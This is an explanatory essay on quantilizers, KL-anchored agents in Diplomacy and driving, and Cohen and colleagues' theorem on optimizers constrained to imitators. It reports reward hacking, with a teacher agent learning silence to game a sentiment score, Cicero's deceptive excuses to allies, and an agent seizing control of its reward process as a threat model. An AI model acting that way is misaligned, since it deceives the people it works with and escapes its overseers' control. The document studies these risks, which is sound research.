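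So everyone who prefers higher scores can agree on the quantilizer, whether they are cautious or optimistic and whatever increasing utility function they apply to the scores. For example, the 0.1-quantilizer dominates best-of-10 because best-of-10 is subject to the same cap. Conversely, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, under mild assumptions, a policy that does at least as well as an expert under every weighting function dominates the expert.

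A limit on KL divergence does not produce this agreement. In the first example, someone who only wants a score of at least 10 would choose the 0.1-quantilizer, which always achieves this. Someone who only wants 100 could stay within the quantilizer's divergence of 3.3 bits and score 100 about 64% of the time, but would score 0 about a third of the time. Neither policy dominates the other, so a designer who limits KL divergence still has to decide how much each score is worth.

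The agreement on quantilizers may not hold when an action's results are uncertain and its score is only their average. The quantilizer then dominates in average scores but not necessarily in results. For example, a gambler may prefer courier B to courier A even though a quantilizer that uses averages ranks A higher.

The agreement also depends on the reference that defines the cap. In the earlier example of four routes across a town, drivers take the motorway on 2% of trips and a 0.1-quantilizer takes it on 20%. If another company's drivers take it on only 0.5% of trips, the quantilizer takes it 40 times as often as they do. A cap of 10 relative to that company would allow the motorway on at most 5% of trips, so the first quantilizer would exceed the cap and be excluded from the comparison.

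Most importantly, the agreement covers only the score that the quantilizer uses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that best-of-n dominates its reference and calls it "a safer policy", because even its worst results score higher on average. But this dominance makes best-of-n safer only against harms that lower the score.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a proxy's error by how often it disagrees with the true score about which of two draws from the reference is better. They judge a policy by its win rate, the chance that its response is truly better than a draw from the reference. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this standard, though too large an n still leads to reward hacking.

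A small error of this kind can hide a large failure. Suppose a proxy ranks everything correctly except that it puts the truly worst 1% of actions at the top. It is wrong about only 2% of pairs. A 0.1-quantilizer that uses it has a win rate of 86%. A 0.01-quantilizer picks only from that worst 1% and has a win rate of 0.5%, even though it dominates the 0.1-quantilizer according to the proxy.

### Pooling demonstrators

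Both weighting functions are concave, meaning that their curves bend downwards, so the best outcomes get more weight than their probabilities. Economists would call anyone who valued gambles this way risk-seeking, which is odd for a method meant to be cautious. A quantilizer is cautious about departing from its reference, but among references with the same average score, it scores higher on average with more erratic ones. If one team of demonstrators always scores 10 and another scores 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, both teams average 10. A 0.1-quantilizer averages 10 with the first team as its reference and 100 with the second.

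Designers who want an agent to avoid gambles need another method. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a defender of risk-averse AIs says that the kind of risk aversion proposed is diminishing marginal utility, where each further gain is worth less than the last. The defender adds that this is compatible with maximising expected utility, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. If each action's score were known with certainty, giving a quantilizer diminishing marginal utility would not change its behaviour, because the actions would keep the same ranking.

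Concavity also means that merging two groups of demonstrators and quantilizing over the whole pool gives an expected score at least as high as picking one group at random, in proportion to its size, and quantilizing within it. If the groups reach a score with different probabilities, w applied to the average probability, weighted by group size, is at least the weighted average of w applied to each.

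But pooling the groups can mean that most of the selected actions come from one group. Suppose 95% of demonstrators are honest, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 80, and 5% cheat and always score 100. Applying a 0.1-quantilizer within each group gives an average score of 77, and 5% of the actions come from cheats. Pooling the groups raises the average to 89, but half the actions then come from cheats. At q = 0.05, all of them do. Best-of-10 sampling from the pooled group selects a cheat's action about 40% of the time, which is the chance that ten draws include at least one.

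The density cap allows all this. Quantilizing within each group would keep the cheats at 5%, but that requires sorting the demonstrators into the right groups, and a designer who could identify the cheats would do better to leave them out.

The theory of concave weights gives a tighter limit on the hidden costs of such selection. A theorem by Jin and colleagues implies that, if no action may become more than 1/q times likelier than under the reference distribution, the highest possible average cost is the average over the costliest fraction q of that distribution. In the earlier example where 30% of random actions were harmful, this lowers the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer from 300 to 100. To use the tighter limit, however, designers have to know how costly the worst actions are as well as the average cost.

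Variety in a reference can also be valuable, especially when the right score is uncertain. GX-Chen and colleagues train a model on a range of possible reward functions and score it under each one by the best of n sampled answers. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and each gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to everything else. A model that always gives one of these answers averages 0.5 however many samples are drawn, while a model that gives each half the time averages 0.75 with two samples. The researchers prove that, with at least two samples, an even split is the only optimal policy for any number of equally likely reward functions of this kind. With a single known reward function, always giving its best answer remains optimal.

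### Maximising a quantile

Quantile maximisation is a different rule from quantilizing. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies people who choose the action whose outcome at a fixed quantile, such as the median, is best. Unlike quantilizers, they need no reference distribution over actions and don't choose at random. Someone who uses the 40th percentile prefers courier A, because B's 40th percentile is a lost parcel. Someone who uses the 60th prefers B, whose 60th percentile is same-day delivery. Both would make the same choice if same-day delivery were worth 400 instead of 4.

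A quantile maximiser's w jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, whereas a quantilizer's w rises steadily until p reaches q. In the example with scores of 0, 10 and 100, the 95th percentile is 10, while the 0.1-quantilizer's score is the average from the 90th percentile up, which is 19. If the top score rises from 100 to a million, the 95th percentile is still 10 but the quantilizer's average becomes 100,009. The quantilizer's behaviour stays the same because it depends only on how actions rank.

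Quantiles also let us use only an ordering of states to compare agents whose results vary, even when neither agent dominates the other. Rostek reports a theorem by the economist Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only criterion that uses only the ordering and never contradicts dominance. Those who want to avoid utilities could therefore compare agents by their median outcomes, for example, without needing a reference distribution.

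They would still have to choose a quantile, and the result would ignore how good or bad all the other outcomes are. A person who judges by medians is indifferent to whether the worst 49% of outcomes are mild disappointments or disasters. Choosing the lowest or highest quantile is no better, since it means judging an action only by its worst or best possible outcome, however improbable. Rostek advises against using the rule when the spread of outcomes matters. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on a single quantile by letting users specify improvements at several quantiles of a language model's reward, including low ones, where harmful outputs are likely to be.

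Selecting the top fraction can maximise a quantile by accident. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) show this in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* for a search method that repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the highest-scoring percentage and concentrates the next round of samples around them. When scores are noisy, the method optimises a quantile rather than the expected score. Suppose such a search tries each courier many times and keeps the best tenth of deliveries. All the deliveries it keeps are B's, although A is better on average.

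Taylor's quantilizer avoids this problem by ranking actions by expected score. In his experiments, Carey instead ranked whole recorded games by the reward players actually earned, so some of the games he kept may have scored well through luck rather than skill.

### Independence and changes of plan

Philosophers and economists object to rank-dependent preferences mainly because they violate independence, the principle that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Many people's choices violate it too, as the Allais paradox shows. Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* discusses a version in which the outcome depends on a random number from 1 to 100. With the usual prizes, the first choice is between a certain million dollars and a gamble that pays nothing on 1, five million on 2 to 11, and one million on 12 to 100. The second choice is the same except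 that both options pay nothing on 12 to 100. Most people take the safe option in the first case and the gamble in the second, although the two cases differ only on 12 to 100, where both options pay the same.

Expected utility cannot justify this pattern with any utility function, but rank-dependent utility can. If five million is worth twice as much as one million and w(p) = p², the safe option has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.99 in the first choice, while in the second the gamble has a value of 0.02 and the alternative 0.012. According to *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, one could also call the preferences irrational or redescribe the outcomes so that expected utility fits the preferences, but Buchak rejects both responses. As Easwaran explains, she argues that reasoning about means and ends requires every possible improvement to count in a gamble's favour, but does not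 require it to count in proportion to its probability.

Concave weights cannot produce the Allais pattern, but quantilizers violate independence in another way. Suppose every action of one team scores 10, while another team's actions score 50 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A 0.1-quantilizer gets 10 from the first team and 50 from the second. Now suppose we add nine actions that score 0 for every action in each team's record. The quantilizer then gets 10 from the first team and 5 from the second, so the order reverses.

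This reversal would need a defence in a theory of rational preference, but for an engineer it is a consequence of selecting from a diluted record with the same q. Reducing q to 0.01 restores the original scores of 10 and 50. The smaller q gives the quantilizer no extra freedom over the teams' own actions, because these are ten times rarer in the diluted records. Yaari's theory replaces independence with a condition that quantilizers do satisfy, which concerns mixing payments instead of probabilities. Wang's *Distortion, quantile and risk sharing* expresses this mixing as averaging two gambles rank by rank, best with best and worst with worst. A quantilizer's expected score on such a mixture is the average of its expected scores on the two original gambles.

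The second objection is that rank-dependent agents may abandon their plans. Suppose the cautious person in the first Allais choice can wait to choose until they hear whether the number is above 11. Beforehand, they plan to take the certain million. If they then hear that the number is 11 or less, the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of five million. They value it at 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65, against 1 for the certain million, so they switch to the gamble.

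Buchak replies that such a person can either stick to the plan or foresee the switch and take it into account, and that neither is irrational. Another difficulty is that if they evaluate a lifetime of independent gambles together, the risks largely average out and the rule recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility.

This objection matters more for a design rule. Suppose an agent faces two tasks, and the reference succeeds at each one 10% of the time, independently. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans always succeeds at one task or more, and at both 10% of the time, for an average of 1.1 successes. If its plan succeeds at the first task, it usually fails the second. An agent that quantilizes again before the second task would drop that plan and always succeed at the second task, which raises the average to 1.55. But it then succeeds at both tasks 55% of the time, compared with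 1% under the reference, so the density ratio is 55, when the designers meant to allow at most 10. People may find it hard to stick to a plan they no longer like, but designers can program the agent to draw one plan and carry it out.

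## Diplomacy agents anchored to human play

Taylor's quantilizer uses human behaviour to limit the harm an agent can do. A human reference can also help an agent succeed when success depends on cooperating with people. The strongest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support an attack by a neighbouring unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

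A player who holds 18 centres wins. If nobody does, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of those squares across all players. Seven equally good players therefore average 1/7, or 14.3%.

### Conventions that nobody else shares

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, often starting from random moves. This works very well in chess and poker. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. That guarantee does not hold when players need each other's help.

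Suppose two neighbours can take a province if one attacks and the other supports. Either may attack, but they have to agree on who does. If 55% of a program's copies happen to play as though the northern neighbour attacks, that choice works 55% of the time and the opposite choice 45%. Training reinforces the more successful choice until every copy makes it. Another training run could just as easily settle on the southern neighbour. When agents from the two runs play together, both attack or both support, and they fail to take the province.

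*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this in DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Two DORAs from separate training runs were also incompatible. The first scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% against six copies of the first.

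Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent by self-play, starting from networks trained on human games. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Each agent's score depended heavily on the conventions the other six players followed, and an agent that has to play with people needs to follow human conventions.

### Pulling a search towards human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, a method that looks for good moves without straying far from human ones. It values a strategy at its expected score minus λ times its KL divergence from a model of human play, called the anchor. In Diplomacy it works as follows:

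1. A neural network learns from records of human games to predict what a person would do in any position. Its prediction for an action a is τ(a), where an action is a full set of orders for one player's units.
2. On each turn, the program draws up to 30 likely actions for each player from this network.
3. A second network estimates how good the resulting position would be for each player.
4. The program simulates the turn many times. After each round it updates Q(a), the average value that action a would have had against the other players' simulated choices, and adjusts the action's probability.
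5. The program then plays the average of the strategies from all the rounds.

As the rounds go on, the probability of each action in step 4 becomes proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

The same formula applies to language models trained with a KL penalty, except that here Q depends on what the other players do, so the program has to work out all seven players' strategies together.

Suppose the human model assigns a 90% probability to supporting an ally, which is worth a score of 0.20, and a 10% probability to a surprise attack, which is worth 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of e^(0.05/0.1) = 1.65, from 1:9 to about 1:5.5. With λ = 0.01, they rise by a factor of 148, to about 16:1.

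| λ | Chance of the surprise attack | KL divergence from the human model |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.02 bits |
| 0.01 | 94% | 2.8 bits |
| Near 0 | 100% | 3.3 bits |

So λ controls how hard the agent optimises relative to people. Each time an action's probability under the human model halves, the action needs 0.69λ of extra value for the agent to take it as often. An action a million times rarer than supporting the ally must therefore be worth 13.8λ more before the agent takes it equally often. That is 1.38 at λ = 0.1, which is more than a whole game is worth, but only 0.0014 at λ = 0.0001.

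Unlike a quantilizer, piKL has no fixed cap on how much more likely an action can become. Jacob and colleagues prove a looser limit: the long-run KL divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. With a maximum reward of 1 and λ = 0.001, this limit is 1,000 nats, which restricts very little.

The anchor can also be uniform, in which case the method approaches a quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, players make mistakes, but a mistake becomes exponentially rarer the more it lowers the player's payoff. A human anchor adds information about which moves people consider.

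In the Diplomacy experiments, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much when each played against six copies of the imitator. With only a slight pull towards human play (λ = 0.001), piKL scored about 5% more than the same kind of search without an anchor and predicted human moves better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, its advantage was small, at 32.9% against 31.3% for an unanchored search, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

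In chess and Go, adding a moderate amount of search to networks trained to imitate human play made them better at predicting people's moves. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Good players plan ahead, and a network trained only to copy their moves misses some of this planning. A reference model trained on human play can therefore be weaker than the people it learned from.

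### Players with different values of λ

Using a single λ assumes that every player is equally attached to human habits. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead drew a random λ for each simulated player in every round. A player with a high λ behaves much like the imitator, while one with a low λ mostly pursues its score. They combined this search with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. They trained one version, Diplodocus-High, with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and another, Diplodocus-Low, with 0.0001 and 0.1.

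When playing, both versions drew λ for all seven players from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but chose their own moves with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when they used 0.01 for more varied and human-like openings. At 0.0001, the human model hardly restrains the agent's own choice. It mainly helps predict the other six players and estimate which positions are good when people are playing.

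Researchers have used the same approach in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the anchor fixed throughout training so that the agent does not drift from human conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that in three-player Hanabi, imitators trained on limited data scored zero in 71% of games, and anchored self-play reduced that share to 0.3%.

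### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. DORA, BRBot and the two versions of Diplodocus each played 50 games. BRBot had trained to do as well as possible against six imitators.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
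|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranks are among the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games. They are based on Elo ratings that account for the strength of the opponents and the country each player started with. The two versions of Diplodocus also had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

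Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too large to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error, but the gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error. Since BRBot also learned from human data, the tournament is good evidence for using such data but weak evidence for piKL in particular.

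The methods differed more clearly in the researchers' games between programs. Against a varied population of programs, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. An agent that began with human-trained networks and then trained by self-play without an anchor scored only 15%, so starting from human play was not enough to match Diplodocus. However, five of the eight programs in the population used the same search method as the Diplodocus agents, which may have favoured those agents.

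Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, though one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". They criticised DORA for starting conflicts with too many neighbours at once and for failing to account for the grudges this caused.

But Diplodocus did not play like a typical human. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player. As Germany, normally a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, it supported Zijlstra's units until he left himself slightly open, then launched a crippling attack. Dharna and colleagues suggest that such agents accept risks for a higher average score, while people give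 more weight to the worst outcomes.

An agent anchored to human play can also learn human tricks. Zijlstra helped develop Cicero, a related agent that negotiates in ordinary language. Cicero sometimes stopped answering an ally whose plan it didn't intend to follow, then apologised for not having seen the message in time, and players often forgave it. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up this excuse from its training data.

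### What the score left out

The rules of Diplomacy define the score, so Diplodocus was maximising its true goal. DORA did badly because it had learned to work with partners who didn't play like people. The tournament shows that a human reference helps an agent coordinate with people, but it does not test whether such a reference stops an agent from exploiting a bad proxy. If the surprise attack in the two-action example were truly worth 0.10 but scored 0.25, an agent with λ = 0.01 would still choose it 94% of the time.

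Driving simulators come closer to such a test because their scores leave out much of what matters on a road. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Some of the cars were also trained with a KL penalty for departing from a model that imitated human drivers. The researchers then tested each car among vehicles replaying recorded human trips, in 10,000 scenarios held out of training.

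Cars without an anchor caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. An anchor trained to imitate just 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%, and one trained on three hours reduced it to 0.6%. The 30-minute anchor helped even though it completed only 37% of scenarios by itself. But cars with that anchor left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for cars without one. Cars with and without the anchor completed about 97% of scenarios safely.

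The severity of the collisions is more relevant to bad proxies than their number, because the reward treated a scrape and a high-speed crash alike, while fewer collisions could just mean better coordination, as in Diplomacy. The change in speed at impact exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the unanchored cars' collisions, compared with 2.0% of the anchored cars'. The reward was also worth more the sooner a car arrived, so unanchored cars rushed, finishing in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for anchored cars. In this case the human reference limited harms that the reward ignored, though the evidence comes only from simulation, and the replayed vehicles could not react to the car.

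The form of the penalty matters too. piKL averages the log ratio over the agent's actions, so an action that people never take incurs an infinite penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues average it over the human model's actions, which mainly penalises a car for giving up common human actions and does little to exclude dangerous new ones. A car could spend half its time on a manoeuvre that the model never makes, keep the human proportions otherwise, and incur a penalty of only 1 bit.

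Anchors also helped in other comparisons, but by smaller margins. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark that scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Self-play scored 0.710 without an anchor, 0.716 with a simple imitator as its anchor and 0.741 with a stronger one. An anchor should raise such a score almost by construction, since the score measures resemblance to human driving. One car even lost marks for driving safely straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. In an earlier experiment, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), the anchor raised collisions from 3.3% to 5.0% when cars drove among their own copies.

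A human reference also depends on which humans it describes. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an imitator on drivers in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its destination 42% of the time. Self-play on Singapore's maps, anchored to the Boston imitator, raised this to 87–94%. Self-play without an anchor reached nearly every destination but drove less like local people. In one Boston scenario, an imitator of Singapore's drivers kept left and hit an oncoming car head-on. After anchored self-play on Boston's maps, the cars in that scenario kept right.

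## Optimising against a learned imitation of humans

The anchors in the Diplomacy and driving experiments were learned imitations of humans. Designers who keep an agent close to an imitator hope to keep it close to real people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such an agent may still behave differently from real people, and that the gap becomes dangerous when the agent is a capable optimiser.

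### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Their first example has two actions, and the trusted human only ever takes the first. Suppose an imitator gives the second action a probability of 1%. The human's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the human is infinite because it sometimes does something the human never does.

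KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees, for example, that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. An agent and a human can therefore both be very close to the imitator in KL divergence and still be infinitely far from each other.

An agent that wants to take the second action can exploit this by taking it half the time at a divergence of 1.6 nats from the imitator, or every time at 4.6 nats. If designers could measure divergence from the human directly, any finite limit would rule out the action.

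Training an imitator minimises the human's divergence from the imitator, and this objective has the same weakness as Cornelisse and colleagues' driving penalty. If the imitator gives a little probability to things the human never does, this barely raises its training loss, yet those small probabilities determine what the agent can do without a large penalty.

Quantilizers have the same weakness when their reference is an imitator. In the two-action example, a 0.01-quantilizer always takes the second action if it scores higher. Taylor's bound still holds, but it limits hidden harm relative to the imitator, which causes some even though the human causes none.

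The reference becomes harder to trust if it is a language model with a prompt such as "a brilliant and well-meaning biologist solves this problem as follows". Many continuations fit that prompt, including plans by someone who wrongly believes they mean well, or by a fictional AI posing as a biologist. Selecting for impressive answers may favour such plans. Ryan Carey adds in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted language model can be modelled as a quantilizer, but only one with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would write the prompt. If that chance is one in a million, a harmful text can be a million times more likely after the prompt than in human writing generally. Defenders of quantilizers can fairly reply that the design was meant to be safer than an unrestricted optimiser, not safer than the language model it draws on.

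### Switching to a simple policy

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could describe how the humans choose their actions. It starts from a simplicity prior like Kosoy's, where each extra bit halves a program's weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the humans' actions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is too demanding for any real computer. The agent maximises some utility function over one long life, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator.

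Suppose the imitator has watched van drivers for years in a town where it has never snowed, and now it snows. The proof goes as follows:

1. For every program the imitator considers, there is a twin that behaves identically until the first snowfall and then maximises the agent's utility function.
2. The twin needs extra code to recognise snow, calculate utility and search for a policy that does well enough. If this takes Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
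3. Until it snows, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
4. When it snows, the twins together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator must then give every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximiser gives it. An agent that starts maximising at the first snowfall therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits over the rest of its life.

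If Δ were 20, the imitator might start maximising in the snow only about once in a million times. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 20 bits (13.9 nats) could do it every time. It would use the same number of bits whether it had ten decisions left to make or ten million.

The full bound, in bits, is

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ),

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the utility function, E is the unprecedented event, v is the expected utility the agent aims for, and ξ is the probability that the ideal predictor gives to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for searching and for Bayes' rule. (To convert bits to nats, one multiplies by log 2. Cohen and colleagues divide by it, which gives a valid but looser bound.)

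Maximising reward is simple in that a short instruction describes it, however intricate the resulting behaviour. The agent can also save its allowance for departing from the imitator by acting like the imitator until something new happens. Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. If the agent recognises this, the humans' good behaviour offers little protection, because the imitator still assigns some probability to them behaving differently in the new situation.

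None of this makes the imitator dangerous when it acts alone. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer an argument by David Krueger that an imitator might come to pursue goals optimally because "accomplish X" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that an advanced imitator could easily tell human planning from optimal planning, since no human has ever taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task. This is consistent with the theorem, because a one-in-a-million chance of inhuman behaviour matters little in a system that only samples from its predictions, even though an optimiser can turn that chance into a certainty. The reply is less convincing for an imitator with powers no human has had, since there are no records of what people do with them.

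Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. Under a limit of 0.01, an agent could move 1% of its probability onto an action that humans never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions that maximise the score become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. With a perfect imitation, a finite limit on KL divergence would at least exclude everything that humans never do.

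### Why more data helps so slowly

A few winters of data would teach the imitator how people drive in snow, but eventually something else would happen for the first time. More data raises the penalty for switching mainly by using up the events that are easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

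Their proof uses a very simple event, the arrival of a particular time step. After a million steps, for example, the next power of two is step 2²⁰, and the exponent 20 takes five binary digits to write. After a trillion steps, the next is step 2⁴⁰, whose exponent takes six. With a million times as much data, describing this kind of event takes about one more bit. In both cases, the event arrives before the data has grown by a tenth.

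Cohen and colleagues say the result is otherwise independent of the amount of training data. This isn't quite right, because the last term of the bound depends on the probability of the whole history, which shrinks as the history gets longer. The bits needed to specify a number of roughly that size grow with the logarithm of the history's length, so a thousand times more data could add only about 10 bits to the bound.

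In the time-step example, the ideal imitator gives some weight to the hypothesis that van drivers will all become maximisers at step 1,048,576. A real imitator, such as a neural network, may never represent such an odd hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but they accept that this may not be enough for the theorem to hold in practice. They also point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This supports the claim that new situations never run out, but not the claim that a network gives some weight to maximising behaviour in them.

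A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post objects that if an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. The imitator's best guess may be quite normal, but the theorem concerns the small probability it leaves for other behaviour. Better extrapolation would have to shrink that probability enormously to restrain an optimiser, because halving it adds only 0.69 nats to the penalty.

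### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used a version of the language model Mixtral trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation and also served as the imitator for an agent that played the teacher. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

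The researchers first tried the usual penalty on each token's divergence, but had trouble setting its size. A small penalty became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a large one kept it from learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a related problem. For the agent to come within ε of the best possible score, the weight on the penalty must shrink roughly in proportion to ε. A penalty that weak may pull the agent back only after the best responses have become exponentially less likely.

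Cohen and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on each agent's total divergence over the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 8. The teacher then has room for six friendly exchanges, worth 5.4, or 32 silent ones, worth 16. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

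Most of the divergence came early in the conversation. Once teacher and student had exchanged several blank lines, Mixtral itself would have predicted another, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agents limited to 10 nats could not use single spacing or guarantee silence within that limit, but they used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows which teacher it chose and how often. The 95% margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

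| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by the standards of 2026, but it doesn't take much judgement to prefer a teacher who answers.

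The researchers also trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total allowance, which halved the divergence available per token. Despite this tighter limit, the teacher's empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence.

Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. An average of only 0.04 nats per token adds up to about 20 nats over 512 tokens. A divergence of 20 nats allows an agent to do something in every conversation that the imitator would do in only one conversation in 485 million.

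Even 10 nats is a lot, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not count such conversations. Mixtral's training text presumably includes broken transcripts and blank templates, so silence may add few nats partly because Mixtral accurately imitates bad data.

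The experiment also leaves out one step of the theoretical argument, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the theorem, a policy is simple because "maximise reward" is a short description of it. Silence probably did maximise reward here, but it was simple because a repeated blank line is an easy pattern to continue. If the most rewarding policy had required an elaborate series of unusual remarks, Mixtral might have given it a much lower probability. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern with little divergence from the original imitator, but it does not show that a policy can stay close to an imitator just because it maximises reward.

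### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' proposed repair uses the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models of the human. The pessimistic imitator takes the few most credible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human what to do.

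Suppose two models of a driver are equally credible. The first gives the motorway 70%, the ring road 30% and driving on the pavement 0%. The second gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Averaging the models gives the pavement 5%, and an agent allowed to diverge from this average by 3 nats could drive on the pavement every time. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each option, which gives 50%, 30% and 0%, and asks the driver the remaining 20% of the time. Because it gives the pavement 0%, no finite allowance would let an agent drive there.

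If the true model of the driver is among the credible ones, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the driver does. An agent's density ratios, and so its divergence, are then at least as large against the imitator as against the driver. So every agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the real driver, a guarantee that does not hold for an ordinary imitator.

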